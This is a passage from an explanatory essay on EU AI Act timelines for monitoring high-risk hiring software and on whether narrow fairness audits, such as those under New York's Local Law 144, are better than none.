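The regulation postpones most of Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk. Providers of hiring software therefore probably have no duty to monitor it under Article 72 until December 2027, even though the regulation doesn't name Article 72 among the postponed provisions. It is less clear when the duty applies to products. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology laws, lists it as applicable to some product-related systems since 2 August 2026.

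Many older systems will remain exempt after the new date, because the rules apply to systems already on the market before then only if their design changes significantly. Later copies of the same model share this exemption. A recruiter could therefore buy a tool after the deadline that the Act requires nobody to monitor. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

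Galdón-Clavell points out that Article 72 places the monitoring duty on providers, but the organisations that use their software hold much of the data needed to detect bias in hiring. In Barcelona, for example, the public employment service held the shortlists and the vendor held the matching method. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, including an optional template.

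The regulation also lets providers and users of AI systems process sensitive information, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect or correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including artificial data, wouldn't be good enough, and they must delete the information once they have corrected the bias. This removes a legal obstacle to filling gaps in demographic data, but applicants can still decline to state their ethnicity.

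### Whether a narrow audit is better than none

Even an accurate impact ratio doesn't show whether a system is predicting the right thing. In *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) argue that an audit can give official approval to a bad goal if it begins after an organisation has chosen what to predict. They call this "bias laundering", and their main example is the hospital system that predicted costs. An audit like those in New York would not have flagged that system for bias against Black patients.

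Ragnedda and Ruiu want auditors to ask who chose the goal and why, who controls the system, who benefits and who is harmed by its errors, and whether people can contest decisions. They claim that if auditors had asked about the goal, nobody could have treated the choice between cost and medical need as a minor detail. This seems optimistic, because the designers could have answered that sicker patients generally cost more, and the question alone would not have exposed the difference by race.

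ICLR Blogposts' *Fairness Audits as Theater* criticizes audits more broadly. It argues that auditors depend on the companies that pay them and choose measures those companies can pass. It also argues that nothing forces a company to fix what an audit finds, and that the company can use the audit to deflect criticism. The complaint about measures only partly fits Local Law 144, which prescribes the measure but leaves auditors some choice of data and comparison group. The complaint about enforcement fits well, since an employer can publish a very low impact ratio and change nothing.

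The essay's case studies are unreliable, however. It says that the hospital system's developers responded to the audit by removing race from the model's inputs, but race was never an input. The manufacturer and the researchers developed a remedy that changed what the model predicted. The case is a good example of an audit leading to an improvement, although the researchers had far more information than Local Law 144 gives an auditor.

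Some evidence suggests that companies present narrow audits as proof of fairness. Gerchick and colleagues found a vendor that said its audit had ensured its screening was free from the influence of "any biases", although the public version of the audit omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when most applicants' race or sex was unknown, and the researchers found no tool that this auditor had failed. But none of the three studies measured whether regulators, courts or applicants became less critical of a tool after an audit.

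The case for narrow audits is that, without Local Law 144, most of these figures would probably never have become public. Researchers could criticise the random test data and the missing applicants only because employers had to publish something. Wright and colleagues are highly critical of the law but think it may make employers record their results and reconsider whether they need these tools. They can't tell whether it has reduced discrimination. Employers that abandon the software go back to human recruiters and don't have to publish those recruiters' selection rates, so applicants can't compare the two.

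Ragnedda and Ruiu call existing audit requirements necessary, and *Fairness Audits as Theater* describes audits as incomplete rather than useless. A narrow audit is better than none if readers know what it measured, but it can be worse than none if they take it as proof that a tool is fair. The figures themselves do little harm, so restricting the claims that companies and auditors base on them makes more sense than abolishing the audits. Gerchick and colleagues propose public guidelines for how an auditor turns results into an overall verdict. Such guidelines could bar an auditor who doesn't know the race of most applicants from declaring that a tool has passed.
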